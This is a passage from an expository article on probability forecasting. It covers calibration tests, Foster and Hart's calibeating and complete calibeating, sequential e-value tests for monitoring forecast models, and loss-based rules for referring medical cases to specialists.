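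3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in such a game, if there is a good reply to every strategy of the opponent, there is also a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

The proof shows that such a strategy exists but not how to find it, although other researchers have published practical procedures. It also shows that N³ days are enough for an expected error of at most 1/N. For example, 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most ten percentage points, and a million days are enough for at most one point.

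A forecaster can pass a calibration test by following a procedure that requires no knowledge of the weather, so a good calibration record does not prove expertise. A company that sells forecasts could pass the same way.

### Calibeating

Forecasters with expertise would lose it by switching to such a procedure. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how to correct their calibration while keeping their expertise. The method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days on which a forecaster said 70%, the method changes the next 70% forecast to 40%.

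Suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one. The forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but has a Brier score of 0.0625. After each of the two forecasts has appeared once, the method changes every 75% to 100% and every 25% to 0%, so the later forecasts have a Brier score of zero.

Over time, the corrected forecasts beat the originals by at least the originals' miscalibration penalty, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart call this calibeating. With N possible forecasts, the improvement after t days can fall short of that penalty by at most (N/t)(ln(t/N) + 1). For forecasts in steps of 10%, that is about 0.06 after 1,000 days and 0.009 after 10,000. Since a typical miscalibration penalty might be 0.01, the guarantee is of little use in the first few years, although the method usually does better than its worst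 case.

The method is also slow to react. If 1,000 forecasts of 70% have come true 40% of the time, and the true frequency then jumps to 80%, the corrected forecast will still be only about 44% after another 100 such forecasts. The guarantee still holds, because it compares the method with the best single correction for the whole period. Relying more on recent outcomes would make the method adapt faster, but this guarantee wouldn't cover that version.

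### Do these guarantees hold for other scores?

The calibeating result concerned the Brier score, but users who weigh errors differently need different scores. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) asked which guarantees extend to every proper score with bounded losses, a class that excludes the logarithmic score.

If the miscalibration penalty under the Brier score shrinks to zero, so does the penalty under every other bounded proper score. However, calibeating a forecaster under the Brier score does not guarantee calibeating it under the others, as a ten-day example shows.

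| Days | Outcome | Original forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | dry | 20% | 0% |
| 3–5 | dry | 20% | 50% |
| 6–8 | rain | 80% | 50% |
| 9 | rain | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | dry | 80% | 0% |

Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The new ones have a better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but a slightly worse spherical score. They are also worse for a user who only needs to call each day wet or dry. That user makes three wrong calls in ten days with the new forecasts and two with the original ones, because the new forecasts are 50% on six of the days and don't help the user choose.

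The new forecasts lost information that the original ones contained. It never rained on the days when the original forecast was 20% and the new one was 50%. Foster and Hart therefore require calibration within every combination of original and new forecast, which they call complete calibeating. They prove that this carries over to all bounded proper scores. One way to achieve it is to run a separate randomised calibration procedure for each value of the original forecast. In the long run, a user who acts on the new forecasts then loses nothing by ignoring the original ones.

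The simple method of using past frequencies works for every proper score whose losses change smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail for users who change their decision at a sharp threshold. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the original forecaster always gives the same forecast. If the first corrected forecast is a 50% chance of rain and each later one is the past frequency of rain, the corrected forecast is 50% before every dry day and below 50% before every wet one. A user who takes an umbrella at 50% or more is wrong every day, while someone who always takes one is wrong only half the time.

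### Monitoring without false alarms

Automatic corrections can fail, so someone has to check whether the live forecasts are still good. One way is to compare the model's average score with that of a rival, such as a recalibrated copy, and raise an alarm when the difference is statistically significant. A standard test is valid only if the number of forecasts is fixed in advance. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts by two equally good forecasters. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 12% of the time when the evaluator also ran it after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result.

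Their alternative works like a bet against the model in use. The evaluator starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each outcome. The evaluator chooses the factors so that, if the model is at least as good as its rival, the score isn't expected to grow and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check the score every day and stop at any time. Statisticians call such a score an e-value.

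Suppose the model in use says 10% and the rival says 30%. Under the Brier score, the rival is better only if the true chance is above the midpoint, 20%. The evaluator picks a probability on the rival's side of the midpoint, say 25%, and uses these factors:

- 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 if the event happens, and
- 0.75/0.80 = 0.94 if it doesn't.

The average factor is 1 if the true chance is 20%, and below 1 if the true chance is lower. If the true chance is 30%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 140 such forecasts.

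Tests that allow people to check the results at any time are slower to detect problems, especially when outcomes are delayed. Henzi and Ziegel compared two ways of correcting ECMWF's rain forecasts for four European airports. At Brussels, five days ahead, the Brier scores were 0.161 and 0.171. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.0002, but the e-value was only 17, just below the threshold of 20. In most of their comparisons, though, the two kinds of test led to the same conclusion.

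An alarm shows only that the rival model is sometimes better, because the test rejects the hypothesis that the model in use is at least as good on every occasion. That justifies an investigation but not an automatic replacement. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) provides similar tests of calibration itself, which need no rival. In medicine, however, a model can lose calibration because doctors are using it to prevent the illness it predicts, so investigators have to find out why the forecasts no longer match the outcomes.

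### Referring cases to a person

A system can also pass a case to a person, which helps if referral has a lower expected loss than the system's own best decision. Suppose leaving an ill patient untreated carries a loss of 100 units, treating a healthy one a loss of 10, and referral to a specialist who is always right a loss of 2. If the chance of illness is p, not treating has an expected loss of 100p and treating has one of 10(1 − p), so referral is the best option when p is between 2% and 80%. If the loss from referral is 6, the range shrinks to between 6% and 40%, and above about 9 referral is never worthwhile. Real specialists make mistakes, so the loss from referral should include the expected loss from their errors.

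This rule relies on the model's probability, which may be wrong. If an overconfident model gives 1% when the true chance is 10%, following the rule means sending the patient home with an expected loss of 10, when referral would have meant a loss of 2. A model's confidence is least trustworthy on unfamiliar cases, as the test on unknown bacteria showed. A hospital therefore needs other reasons for referral, such as a new scanner, a patient unlike those in the training data, or an alarm from the monitoring test.

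Referring a case to a person helps most when that person can get information the model lacks, for example by examining the patient. A doctor who sees only the same record and the model's score may repeat the model's mistake. The hospital should also record outcomes for referred patients and include them when it evaluates the whole system, because a model can look accurate just by referring every difficult case.

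Referrals tend to rise when staff have the least time. If a hospital normally refers 5% of 1,000 patients a day, its specialists see 50. If an epidemic raises this to 40%, they face 400, and the delay may do more harm than the model's errors would have. Some decisions can't wait for a referral. When a hurricane is a day from the coast, officials must decide whether to evacuate even if the model declines to forecast, so they need to agree on a fallback in advance, such as the forecast of an older model whose errors they know.
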